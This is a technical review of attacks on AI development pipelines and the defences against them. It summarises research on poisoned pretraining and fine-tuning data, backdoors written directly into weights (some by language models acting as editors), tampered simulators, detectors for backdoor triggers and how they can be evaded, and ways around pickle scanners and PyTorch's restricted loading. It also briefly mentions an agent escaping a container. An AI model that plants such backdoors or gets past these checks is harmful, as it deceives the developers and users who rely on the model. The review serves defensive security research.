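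Altered models may also be missing from these reports partly because few attackers have wanted to make them. Thieves can immediately sell stolen credentials or use stolen computing power, whatever work the victim does, but a subtly faulty model is useful only to someone who wants that particular model to fail.

The victims have not been looking for altered models either. LiteLLM, Lightning AI, Snyk and HiddenLayer published instructions for people who had installed the bad packages. They recommended replacing credentials, removing the malware and checking logs or bills, and Lightning AI also told users to rebuild their systems from a clean state. None suggested comparing checkpoints with copies made before the attack, so a team could follow every instruction and still resume training from a checkpoint the intruder had changed.

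## Experiments on altering models through the pipeline

The attackers who tampered with Lightning could run code on training machines. An intruder with that access can often change the training data, the saved weights and the simulator. Researchers have studied what an intruder could do to a model by altering models and measuring how much they had to change and whether tests exposed the change.

Most of these experiments implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour, along with the model's scores on ordinary tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code in a model file. A malware scanner may find the code, but a backdoor is part of what the model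 has learned, so a backdoored model's file can be safe to open.

### Poisoned documents in the training data

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many bad documents it takes to corrupt this stage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of random words. They wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

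The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged writing, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents to work on them, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

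In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the model's scores on standard tests barely changed. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a 24-billion-weight model whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. The triggers switched its output from English to French or German about 99% of the time.

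A fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to find through random checks as the dataset grows. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. If ordinary documents are equally long, the chance that a randomly selected document is poisoned is 420,000 divided by the total number of tokens in the dataset.

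| Size of dataset | Documents | Poisoned share | Chance that 10,000 documents include a poisoned one | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7.1 million | 0.0035% | 30% | 85,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155 million | 0.00016% | 1.6% | 1.8 million |
| 1 trillion tokens | 595 million | 0.00004% | 0.4% | 7.1 million |

The first two rows match the smallest and largest models in the experiment, while the third assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a larger dataset. In each case the reader has to check about 1.2% of the documents. At 30 seconds per document, checking that share of the 260-billion-token dataset would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

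Software that checks every document would probably catch long runs of random words, but other poison looks more like ordinary writing. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote documents, such as a note about a routine repair, that stated in plain prose that a certain command belonged with a certain kind of file path. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands.

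The backdoor survived, and when a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name, the agent could respond with a command to download and run an attacker's program. The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, did this for 92.7% of such requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. None of the agents did it on a standard set of clean requests. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

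The 92.7% figure is less alarming than it looks, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it issued the command even once. An agent that issued the command on only 8% of attempts could reach about the same score. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is fair because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

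This attack also needed far more poison than the gibberish attack did. A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. That figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse. Still, 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour an attacker might want.

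Hu and colleagues assumed an outsider who could only publish text that the developer might collect. An intruder on the training machine could also change the smaller private datasets that developers use after pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. With those 90 examples, the attack succeeded on over 90% of requests containing the trigger and had almost no effect on the rest. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards correct answers. It reports that 200 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the dataset's size.

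Robot recordings are open to the same attack. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), researchers added a few poisoned recordings to the training data of a small policy that follows spoken-style instructions. A trigger word at the start of an instruction then sent the arm to one fixed position, regardless of its camera input.

Checking examples one by one can also give the wrong answer. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some poisoned examples did not create a backdoor by themselves but did when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. A team that tested a suspicious batch separately could therefore judge it harmless, add it to the main dataset and end up with a backdoored model.

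### Editing the weights directly

An intruder who can overwrite a checkpoint can add a backdoor to the model without changing its training data. Researchers have written backdoors directly into weights for years, but experts had to choose which weights to change and how to calculate the new values. In November 2026, two groups used language models to do that work.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of three small networks and a description of the backdoor to insert. The language models could not run the networks or see any task data. One network sorted news articles by topic and had about 500 million weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.02% of them, after which the network labelled all 1,710 articles containing the trigger as sport. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%.

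The other four editors failed on this network, with success rates below 4%, and two of them damaged its ordinary accuracy so badly that any test would reveal it. All five succeeded on a much smaller network that reads handwritten digits. GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six weights to make it read every digit with a white patch in the corner as a zero, and its accuracy stayed at 94.99%. That network has about 235,000 weights, five times as many as the UR10e arm's policy, so having few weights does not protect a network. Wang and colleagues did not have complete records of their attempts, so their results do not show how often a new request would succeed.

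Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave the editor more help by letting it test its edits on several hundred labelled film or business reviews. The editor was an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It had to make three language models, with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, call a positive review negative when a certain symbol followed it. Over 18 sessions, the edited models did this for 99.2% of positive reviews on average, and for 97.6% of those of the kind the editor had not seen. A session took about 16 minutes and cost $1.74.

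DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the editors that failed on the news network. The tasks and networks differed, but feedback probably explains much of its improvement in the review experiment. Its first attempts there also misfired on similar symbols, raising some error rates by 25 to 55 percentage points, but it reduced the increase to about 4 points by testing and revising. To do this, it needed the model, some data and a graphics processor, which an intruder on a real training machine would often have.

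Average scores on general tests moved by less than 1.7 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues give two more reasons why a routine check might miss the edits. First, the edited model wrongly called a few more reviews negative but wrongly called a few fewer positive, so its overall accuracy was almost unchanged. Second, the edits could be small. In one session the editor changed 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights, all belonging to a single neuron. However, another edit lowered its model's score on a mathematics test by more than six points, which a careful developer might have noticed.

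These results weaken the argument that subtle tampering requires an expert. But in both experiments, which tested only classification, the people giving the instructions had chosen a simple behaviour and a clear trigger. Subtly bad advice from a large assistant on one subject would be harder to specify and check. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* comes somewhat closer to this case.

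In one experiment, researchers changed 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert false medical facts, and the model repeated them while performing as well as before on other medical tasks. They checked 1,025 such facts. This tampering needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about an affected drug or disease could receive the false answer.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests whether a backdoor in a published robot policy survives when users train the policy further on their own recordings. The researchers placed the backdoor in the parts of the policy that further training changes least. After clean training, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 79.8% of the time on real ones, compared with 31.7% and 36.6% for an older attack. Without the trigger, the tampered policies completed 95.0% of their tasks and normal ones completed 96.4%, a difference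 most teams would attribute to chance.

### A simulator that punishes the right action

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. An intruder who controls the simulator can therefore influence what the policy learns without directly changing its weights. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with an attack called Daze, which changes what the policy observes and which actions the simulator carries out. Daze doesn't change the rewards or need to know them.

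On about 1% of steps, the tampered simulator adds a trigger to the observation. If the policy then takes the action the attacker wants, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for the next few steps and moves the robot at random. Random movement nearly always earns less reward, so the policy learns to take the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy in such a simulator always does this and is also the best policy for the genuine task, provided random actions are never the best choice.

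The policies came close to this. In three standard simulated tasks, they responded to the trigger as intended between 92.4% and 98.5% of the time. When the trigger was absent, they earned about 6% less reward than normal policies in one task and slightly more in the other two. Differences of this size could easily arise between ordinary training runs.

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned policies to real robots. A wheeled TurtleBot that normally stopped for another robot at a crossing accelerated into it when the trigger was present. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. These demonstrations show that poisoned behaviour can carry over from a simulator to a real robot, but they don't establish how reliably it does. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports a backdoor on a real TurtleBot3 with a trigger that an attacker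 can print. This matters because an attacker outside the robot can alter what its camera sees but not its other sensor readings.

Older attacks changed the rewards directly. In four Atari games, one of them made policies respond to the trigger every time, slightly more often than Daze did. It did poorly in the simulated robot tasks, where actions vary continuously, but Rathbun and colleagues had adapted it for those tasks themselves, and a better adaptation might work. They assumed that the attacker cannot reach the reward calculation, but an intruder on the training machine often could, so some real break-ins would be easier for the attacker than their test.

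Daze does not alter the simulated physics, so it does not measure the effect of false friction or weight. A policy trained in a simulator that made every object too slippery would probably grip badly in the real world. The team would notice the poor grip but might not suspect an intruder.

Daze's trigger also never appears in normal operation, whereas the arm in the earlier example fails on ordinary requests, those with targets inside a small cube. A policy that failed on those targets would not be doing its normal job, so the proof would not apply. Hu and colleagues' file paths suggest that ordinary inputs can work as triggers in language models, but that is only indirect evidence about a robot arm.

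Rathbun and colleagues knew of no defence that would work directly against Daze. Several methods compare a suspect policy's behaviour with clean data, but a team using a tampered simulator has none. The odd steps also resemble domain randomization, in which developers deliberately vary a simulation so that the policy can cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code users can inspect. This would help against a dishonest supplier, but an intruder might alter the installed copy and restore it after training.

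### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Ordinary tests rarely expose a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger, so researchers have built tools that look for signs of a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses the fact that poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model in 510 ways to make it repeat training data, then looks for recurring phrases and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

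The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models with a harder kind of backdoor, which made the model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Even a 1% rate would produce some 20,000 false alarms across the two million models on the Hugging Face Hub.

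The scanner may do worse on a model whose weights were edited directly, because that model was not trained on poisoned examples and has none to repeat. The scanner also benefits when part of a trigger is enough to set off a backdoor, which is often the case, but the models edited by Liu and colleagues mostly did not respond to symbols similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

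An attacker who knows how a detector works has a large advantage. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then built 16 backdoors to avoid the layers the method examined, and it found none of them. In the eight where the attacker filled those layers with noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better method might recover it, but the attacker could then adapt again.

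Some methods provide clues to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search of a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The search produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which did not set off the backdoor but would help an investigator decide where to look.

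Other detectors watch a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple detectors of this kind could tell when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Given one harmful case and one normal case, they ranked the harmful one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Such detectors can raise an alarm only once the trigger has appeared, and they have to measure the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Through most of the network, a language detector still classified the text as English, although the switch was already under way.

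### From a flaw in a tool to a corrupted model

To corrupt a model through a flaw in a development tool, an attacker needs access to a machine in the pipeline, permission to write to something that affects the model, and enough knowledge to make a useful change. The change must then survive any later training, and the resulting model must pass the developer's tests.

The experiments assume access to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues state that they tested what an editor can do once it has the weights, and did not test how an attacker would get them. Evidence on how attackers could get the weights comes from vulnerability reports and incidents such as the Lightning attack.

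The experiments also assume that the attacker has write access. An intruder who takes over an inference server may find only a read token, which doesn't allow changes to the registry's copy of the model. The intruder could still alter the copy on that server, which would affect the robots that server controls but not the next training run. Code inside a training library such as Lightning can usually overwrite the checkpoints.

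The experiments give much stronger support to the claim that an attacker needs little knowledge of the pipeline. Hu and colleagues' poison worked without any information about the later training or the format of the agent's conversations. Daze requires no knowledge of the robot's task. The language models that edited weights located where to make the change on their own, although Liu and colleagues supplied labelled examples and kept the prompt's wording fixed.

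Whether a backdoor survives later training depends on the attack. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test the full training that turns a model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) had already examined that question, and Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor can last through every stage of training in models of up to 4 billion weights. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), an attacker corrupted a 1-billion-weight model while several parties trained it together. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time before safety training and on more than 60% of unsafe requests after it. Safety training erased the change when the attacker made it all at once. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that later training on 10,000 preferred and rejected answers weakened an attack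 on a 3-billion-weight model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time and the model became less useful.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that backdoors written into the weights survive fine-tuning better than those created by poisoned data. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the way the poison is written also matters. Poison that plainly stated the rule worked on 92.7% of requests after all the later training, while poison written as example conversations worked on only 3.2%.

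Later training can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) considers a model with a slight tendency to consult a server the attacker controls. If the server's answers help the model earn rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning will strengthen that tendency. This only works if the training system allows internet connections and uses a public dataset, so a developer could prevent it by blocking those connections. Specialised training can remove some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, but no method guarantees removal.

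The experiments provide strong evidence that altered models can still score normally on ordinary tests. The evidence that they can evade dedicated searches for tampering is weaker, because few experiments tested a new attack against the best available detector.

| Link | Poisoned data | Edited weights | Altered simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Assumed, though an outsider may only need to publish text | Assumed | Assumed |
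| Right to write | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Knowledge of the pipeline | Little needed in tests | Little needed for simple behaviours | Little needed in tests |
| Survival of later training | Shown in models of up to 4 billion weights | Shown for some attacks, including on robot policies | Shown for the move to a real robot, not for further training |
| Evasion of ordinary tests | Shown | Shown, with some exceptions | Shown in most tasks |

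None of these experiments went all the way from a flaw in a real tool to a corrupted model in use, so they do not show how likely a complete attack is. Multiplying separate estimates for each step would probably be misleading, because one break-in can accomplish several steps at once. For example, an intruder with full control of a training machine has access, write permission, and the scripts and settings that show how the pipeline works.

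The intruder can also choose when to alter the model. If they change the final checkpoint after training, just before the developer converts it for the robot, the change does not have to survive further training, and the converter's comparison would not reveal it.

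## Tests of defences

An intruder who alters a finished checkpoint can get past a developer's ordinary tests, but other defences might still keep the intruder out or expose the change afterwards. Researchers have attacked several of these defences and found that some work as their makers promise. Those promises are often narrow. A safer file format, for example, reliably stops a file from running code, but it doesn't change what the numbers in the file make a robot do.

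### Files that hold only numbers

Safetensors, Hugging Face's replacement for pickle, stores weights in a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is a short text that lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file contains the weights.

A block of 6 rows and 64 columns, at four bytes a number, takes up 6 × 64 × 4 = 1,536 bytes. If the header of a safetensors file gives positions 0 to 1,000 for that block, the loader can detect the mismatch and reject the file. If the sizes match, it copies the bytes into memory. A pickle file can contain instructions to look up a Python function and call it, but the safetensors format has no such instructions.

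The program that reads the file could still contain a mistake. The security company Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. This is good evidence, but the audit covers only the version the auditors read.

Safetensors leaves out some things that developers need. A training checkpoint often includes the state of the training algorithm, which is easier to save with pickle. Some models also come with their own Python code, and the format of the weights does not protect a user who agrees to run that code. LeRobot saved its policies as safetensors files but still had a critical flaw, because its policy server used pickle for messages.

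Old files also need converting, and the converter has to open them. In 2024 researchers at HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious pickle file to take over the service that converted models to safetensors on the Hugging Face Hub, then propose changes to other people's models in the name of Hugging Face's conversion bot. A converter that opens untrusted files needs the same isolation as any other program that runs untrusted code.

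Adoption is incomplete. Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found that 44.9% of popular models on the Hub still used pickle.

### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to train neural networks, offers a compromise for people who still have pickle files. Its `weights_only` option replaces Python's usual loader with one that calls only functions on an approved list, such as those that rebuild blocks of weights. For years users had to turn the option on, until version 2.6, released in January 2025, made it the default.

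In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run code even with the option on. The restriction applied to pickle data, but PyTorch's loading function also accepted TorchScript archives, which store a model together with a program for running it. The function passed these archives to a different loader that did not apply the restriction. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, which affected version 2.5.1 and earlier.

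The attack bypassed the approved list rather than exploiting a flaw in it, much as attackers bypassed the login on Langflow's code checker. People who had turned the option on in an older version were still vulnerable, and may have been more willing to open strangers' files because they trusted the option.

Restricted loading also rejects some harmless files. Kellas and colleagues found that such policies could not load 15% of the popular pickle models. According to PyTorch's error message, users should turn the restriction off only if they trust the source, but doing so will probably make the file load, so researchers with a deadline may be tempted to take the risk.

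Kellas and colleagues tried to give users less reason to switch the protection off by creating a separate list of approved functions for each machine-learning library. Their program reads a library's source code, works out which functions the library's genuine models need, and blocks the rest. It rejected every malicious model in their collection and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. About one harmless model in five still failed to load, so some users would still have a reason to switch the protection off.

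### Scanners for malicious model files

A scanner inspects a model file without loading it. Most pickle scanners check the functions that the file would call against a blocklist of dangerous ones. Blocklists repeatedly failed to confine users' code in n8n.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) found 22 ways in which five machine-learning frameworks could load pickle data. Existing scanners for malicious pickle files missed 19 of them entirely. The paper also identified 133 functions in ordinary libraries that an attacker could misuse and that scanners generally did not recognise as dangerous. Files that used these functions evaded nearly every scanner, and 89% of them evaded the best one.

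These percentages come from tests of attacks that experts designed to evade scanners. Scanners might catch a much larger share of the malicious files already on the Hub, since many attackers copy old methods. But a determined attacker can test a file against public scanners before uploading it, so the lower detection rate is the relevant one for targeted attacks.

Attackers have evaded scanners in practice too. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on the Hub that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face used, had not flagged. The attackers had compressed the models in an unusual format and left the pickle data broken partway through. The scanner could not read the broken data properly, but Python follows pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the broken part.

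In December 2025, JFrog reported three more ways to bypass PickleScan, all of which PickleScan's developers had already fixed by September. In one, an error in an archive made the scanner stop, while PyTorch ignored the error and loaded the model. A scanner needs to read a file exactly as the loading program will, including tolerating the same errors.

Scanners also raise false alarms, and users who see many of them may learn to ignore warnings. Protect AI, whose scanner also checks the Hub, had examined 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, nearly 4% of the repositories. Few of those models are likely to be deliberate attacks. JFrog claimed that its scanner removed more than 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raised on the Hub. JFrog sells that scanner, but other scanners wrongly flagged Ultralytics models during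 the 2024 attack, which suggests that the problem is real.

Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can catch careless attacks. However, a clean result is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe and almost no evidence that the weights are free of backdoors.

### What a signature proves

A signature lets users check that they have the same file that somebody approved. It works in five steps.

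1. The developer's computer runs the checkpoint through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The developer combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.
3. The developer publishes the checkpoint, the signature and a matching public key.
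4. The user's computer calculates the hash of the file it received.
5. It uses the public key to check that the private key's owner signed that hash. If anyone has changed the file since then, the check fails.

The user also needs to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the key to an identity such as an email account or a project's build system. It records each signature in a public log, so the owner of the identity can look for signatures they did not make.

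Suppose the robot arm's training finishes at two in the morning and saves a checkpoint whose hash begins with 7c. At ten past two, an intruder changes a few hundred weights so that the arm fails for targets inside the small cube. The file's hash now begins with e4. At nine, an engineer runs the usual tests, which the policy passes, and signs the file. The signature covers the new hash, so when the robot's computer recalculates the hash that afternoon, it matches and the signature is valid.

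The signature correctly showed that the file had not changed since nine, but the intruder had changed it seven hours earlier. Signing even helps the intruder in this example, because everyone downstream now has a good reason to trust the altered policy and will reject the original.

Signing would help if the intruder arrived after the policy was signed. An attacker who stole a write token for the Hub could replace the arm's policy there, but would also need the private key to sign the replacement. This protection works only if the robot's computer refuses unsigned files, because otherwise the attacker can leave the signature out.

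The tools for signing models are new. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software the following month. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that nearly every package on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, was signed, while signatures were rare on PyPI and Hugging Face, so most publishers apparently sign only when they have to.

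### Build records and repeated training

A build record, or provenance attestation, lists the hashes of the files that went into a build, the commands that ran, the machine that ran them and the hash of the result. The build system then signs the whole record.

For the arm, the record would list the training script, simulator version, robot description, settings and checkpoint. If the training system had written the record at two in the morning, it would contain the checkpoint's hash from that time, which began with 7c. At nine, the engineer's signing program could compare that hash with the file's current one, which began with e4, and stop. The developer would know that something had changed the file in between, but not what.

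The record is reliable only if the system that writes it is secure. The attackers who compromised Lightning could have changed the weights just before the program saved them, and the record would still have correctly identified the machine that produced the file. To prevent an intruder from forging the record afterwards, a separate machine has to write and sign it, and code from the training job must not be able to reach the signing key.

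PyPI has accepted build records for packages since late 2024. Its review of 2025 found that about 17% of that year's uploads had one. If LiteLLM's releases normally had build records, the hostile packages would have looked odd without one, because the attackers uploaded them directly instead of using the project's build system. Records would have helped less against the `mistralai` attack, which went through the genuine build system. In both cases, someone would also have had to check the records, and a missing record raises little suspicion while most packages have none.

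Repeating the build on a second machine would catch more tampering. If two separate machines start with the same inputs and produce the same file, an intruder could have tampered with the build only by altering both machines in the same way. Software developers call this a reproducible build.

Training is harder to repeat exactly than compiling a program. Graphics processors add many numbers at once, and the order can vary between runs. On a computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and over millions of steps these differences grow until two runs that nobody has tampered with produce different weights. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training and usually requires identical hardware and software.

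This is practical for the arm, whose training takes one to three hours. A company that spends months training a large language model will not repeat the whole run, but it could repeat parts of it. Suppose training lasts 1,500 rounds and saves a checkpoint every 50, which gives 30 segments. A second machine can load any checkpoint, train for 50 rounds and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. If an intruder altered one segment, repeating three at random would find it only one time in ten. Always repeating the last segment is a better use of the money, because a change made there does not have to survive further training.

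Even a perfect match would not reveal poisoned data or a tampered simulator, because both machines would start from the same bad inputs and produce the same backdoored policy. The build record helps a little. It identifies the dataset and simulator, so a developer who later learns that one of them was bad can find every model made with it.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach, so it can help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Most of the evidence for it comes from looking back at real attacks and asking whether isolation would have changed the outcome.

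| Measure | Flaws it helps against | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool off the public internet | Missing authentication, hard-coded credentials, and unsafe deserialization of network messages | Hostile packages, malicious checkpoints, and intruders already on the private network |
| Run users' code in a separate container or machine | Code injection and sandbox escapes; path traversal, if the container holds few files | Theft of any credentials that the code needs |
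| Use credentials that expire quickly | Later use of stolen tokens | An attacker who acts at once or controls the system that issues them |
| Give each credential one narrow job | Spread from one model or service to others | Damage to the model or service it covers |

Keeping tools off the internet would have prevented most of the break-ins at Ray clusters and Langflow servers. It would not have protected developers from the Ray flaw that worked through a web browser on their own laptops. Some workflow builders have to be public because customers use them. In those cases, the owner can put only the finished chatbot online and keep the editor and administrative functions on a private network. This would not have removed Langflow's flaw in public workflows.

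JFrog's attack on n8n's Python sandbox is the best direct evidence that containers help, because a separate container kept the attack from reaching the main program. But a container is not a complete barrier, since Clark described the JADEPUFFER agent's method of escaping one as working. Owners who expect hostile code should prefer a separate machine that holds no credentials worth stealing.

Expiring credentials would have stopped the second wave of the Ultralytics attack, which used an old publishing token. They might not have been enough to protect LiteLLM, because its compromised security scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step and might have been able to request a new token and use it immediately. Running the scanner in a separate environment without permission to publish would have prevented this.

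For the robot arm, the training machine needs a token that can write to a single folder, and the inference server needs one that can only read a single model. With these tokens, neither machine can change the signed copy that the robots download. An intruder on the training machine could still alter new checkpoints, because the machine needs permission to write them.

Nobody has tested these measures in a controlled trial. TrendAI's two neighbouring Langflow decoys come closest, but they are only one pair.

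### Three days to repair a flaw

Isolation gives owners time to repair flaws, and the US government now requires its agencies to repair some of them very quickly. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued directive BOD 26-04, which tells federal agencies which security updates to install first. One of its reasons was that AI may shorten the time between a fix's release and the first attacks.

An agency asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw: whether it is on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, whether strangers can reach the affected machine over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attack gives total rather than partial control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out the 16 combinations of answers. Five carry a three-day deadline, and in three of those five the agency must also investigate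 whether an intruder has already got in. Six combinations allow 14 days, three allow 60, and the other two let the agency wait for the next major upgrade.

Flaws in AI development tools fall at both ends of this scale. The examples below assume total control, since the attacker can run code.

| Example | On CISA's list | Public | Can be automated | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited Langflow flaw on a public server | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, with an investigation |
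| The same flaw on a private network | Yes | No | Yes | 3 days, with an investigation |
| LeRobot policy server open to the internet | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| The same server on a private network | No | No | Yes | 60 days |
| Training library that runs code from a malicious checkpoint, on a private cluster | No | No | No | Next major upgrade |

This order suits an agency that wants to prevent as many break-ins as possible, but it leaves a serious gap for pipeline integrity, because the last row describes the machine where someone could most usefully alter a model. The flaw in that row would move up if CISA added it to its list, but that depends on someone noticing and reporting an attack. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and only 12 of these were on CISA's list. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disclosure through official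 databases took up to 392 days.

The required investigation is the most useful part of the directive for AI developers, because installing an update prevents further intrusions but does not undo anything an earlier intruder did. The investigation should also include comparing checkpoints with earlier copies.

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch. A three-day rule would have led Langflow's users to install version 1.8.2, which lacked the promised fix.

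Cloud providers that serve the government have more freedom. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies them, allows a provider to first make a flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically, after which the flaw may not need a full repair. FedRAMP also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. The same rule would be sensible for the agencies, now that AI agents can write attack programs.

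Agencies must follow the timetable from 7 December 2026, so nobody can yet measure its effect.

### Does AI-assisted discovery help defenders more?

AI systems now find many of the flaws that these deadlines cover. Trend Micro credits its own system with 21 CVEs in AI tools, but it lists two of them twice, so the total is 19. The company does not report how many of the system's leads its human researchers rejected, so it is hard to judge how much work the system saves. The system also found ways around NVIDIA's fixes for GR00T, which shows that such a system can help test fixes as well as find flaws.

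Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, studied what happens to AI-discovered flaws after publication. He combined a Berkeley database with a personal record of discoveries credited to Anthropic, which gave 1,061 flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Across all software, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of new CVEs. Garrity concluded that flaws found with AI were no more dangerous than others, and that for now advanced models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. Infosecurity Magazine presented the result as an answer to warnings of a "vulnpocalypse" in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

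The two percentages are not quite comparable because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, some published more than four years earlier. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws, at most about 345 could have been published in the same half-year. About 34,900 new CVEs were published in that time, so attackers exploited at most 1% of new flaws. If most AI-discovered flaws were also recent, attackers exploited them slightly more often than new flaws in general. But with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-discovered flaws could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, which is too wide a range to show whether it is higher or lower.

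The sample also contains only flaws whose finders credited AI. Criminals who find flaws with AI do not apply for CVEs, and their discoveries are the ones that would count against Garrity's conclusion. The sample provides little evidence about AI development tools, because the exploited products were mostly general software such as Windows and Linux, along with one AI agent, OpenClaw.

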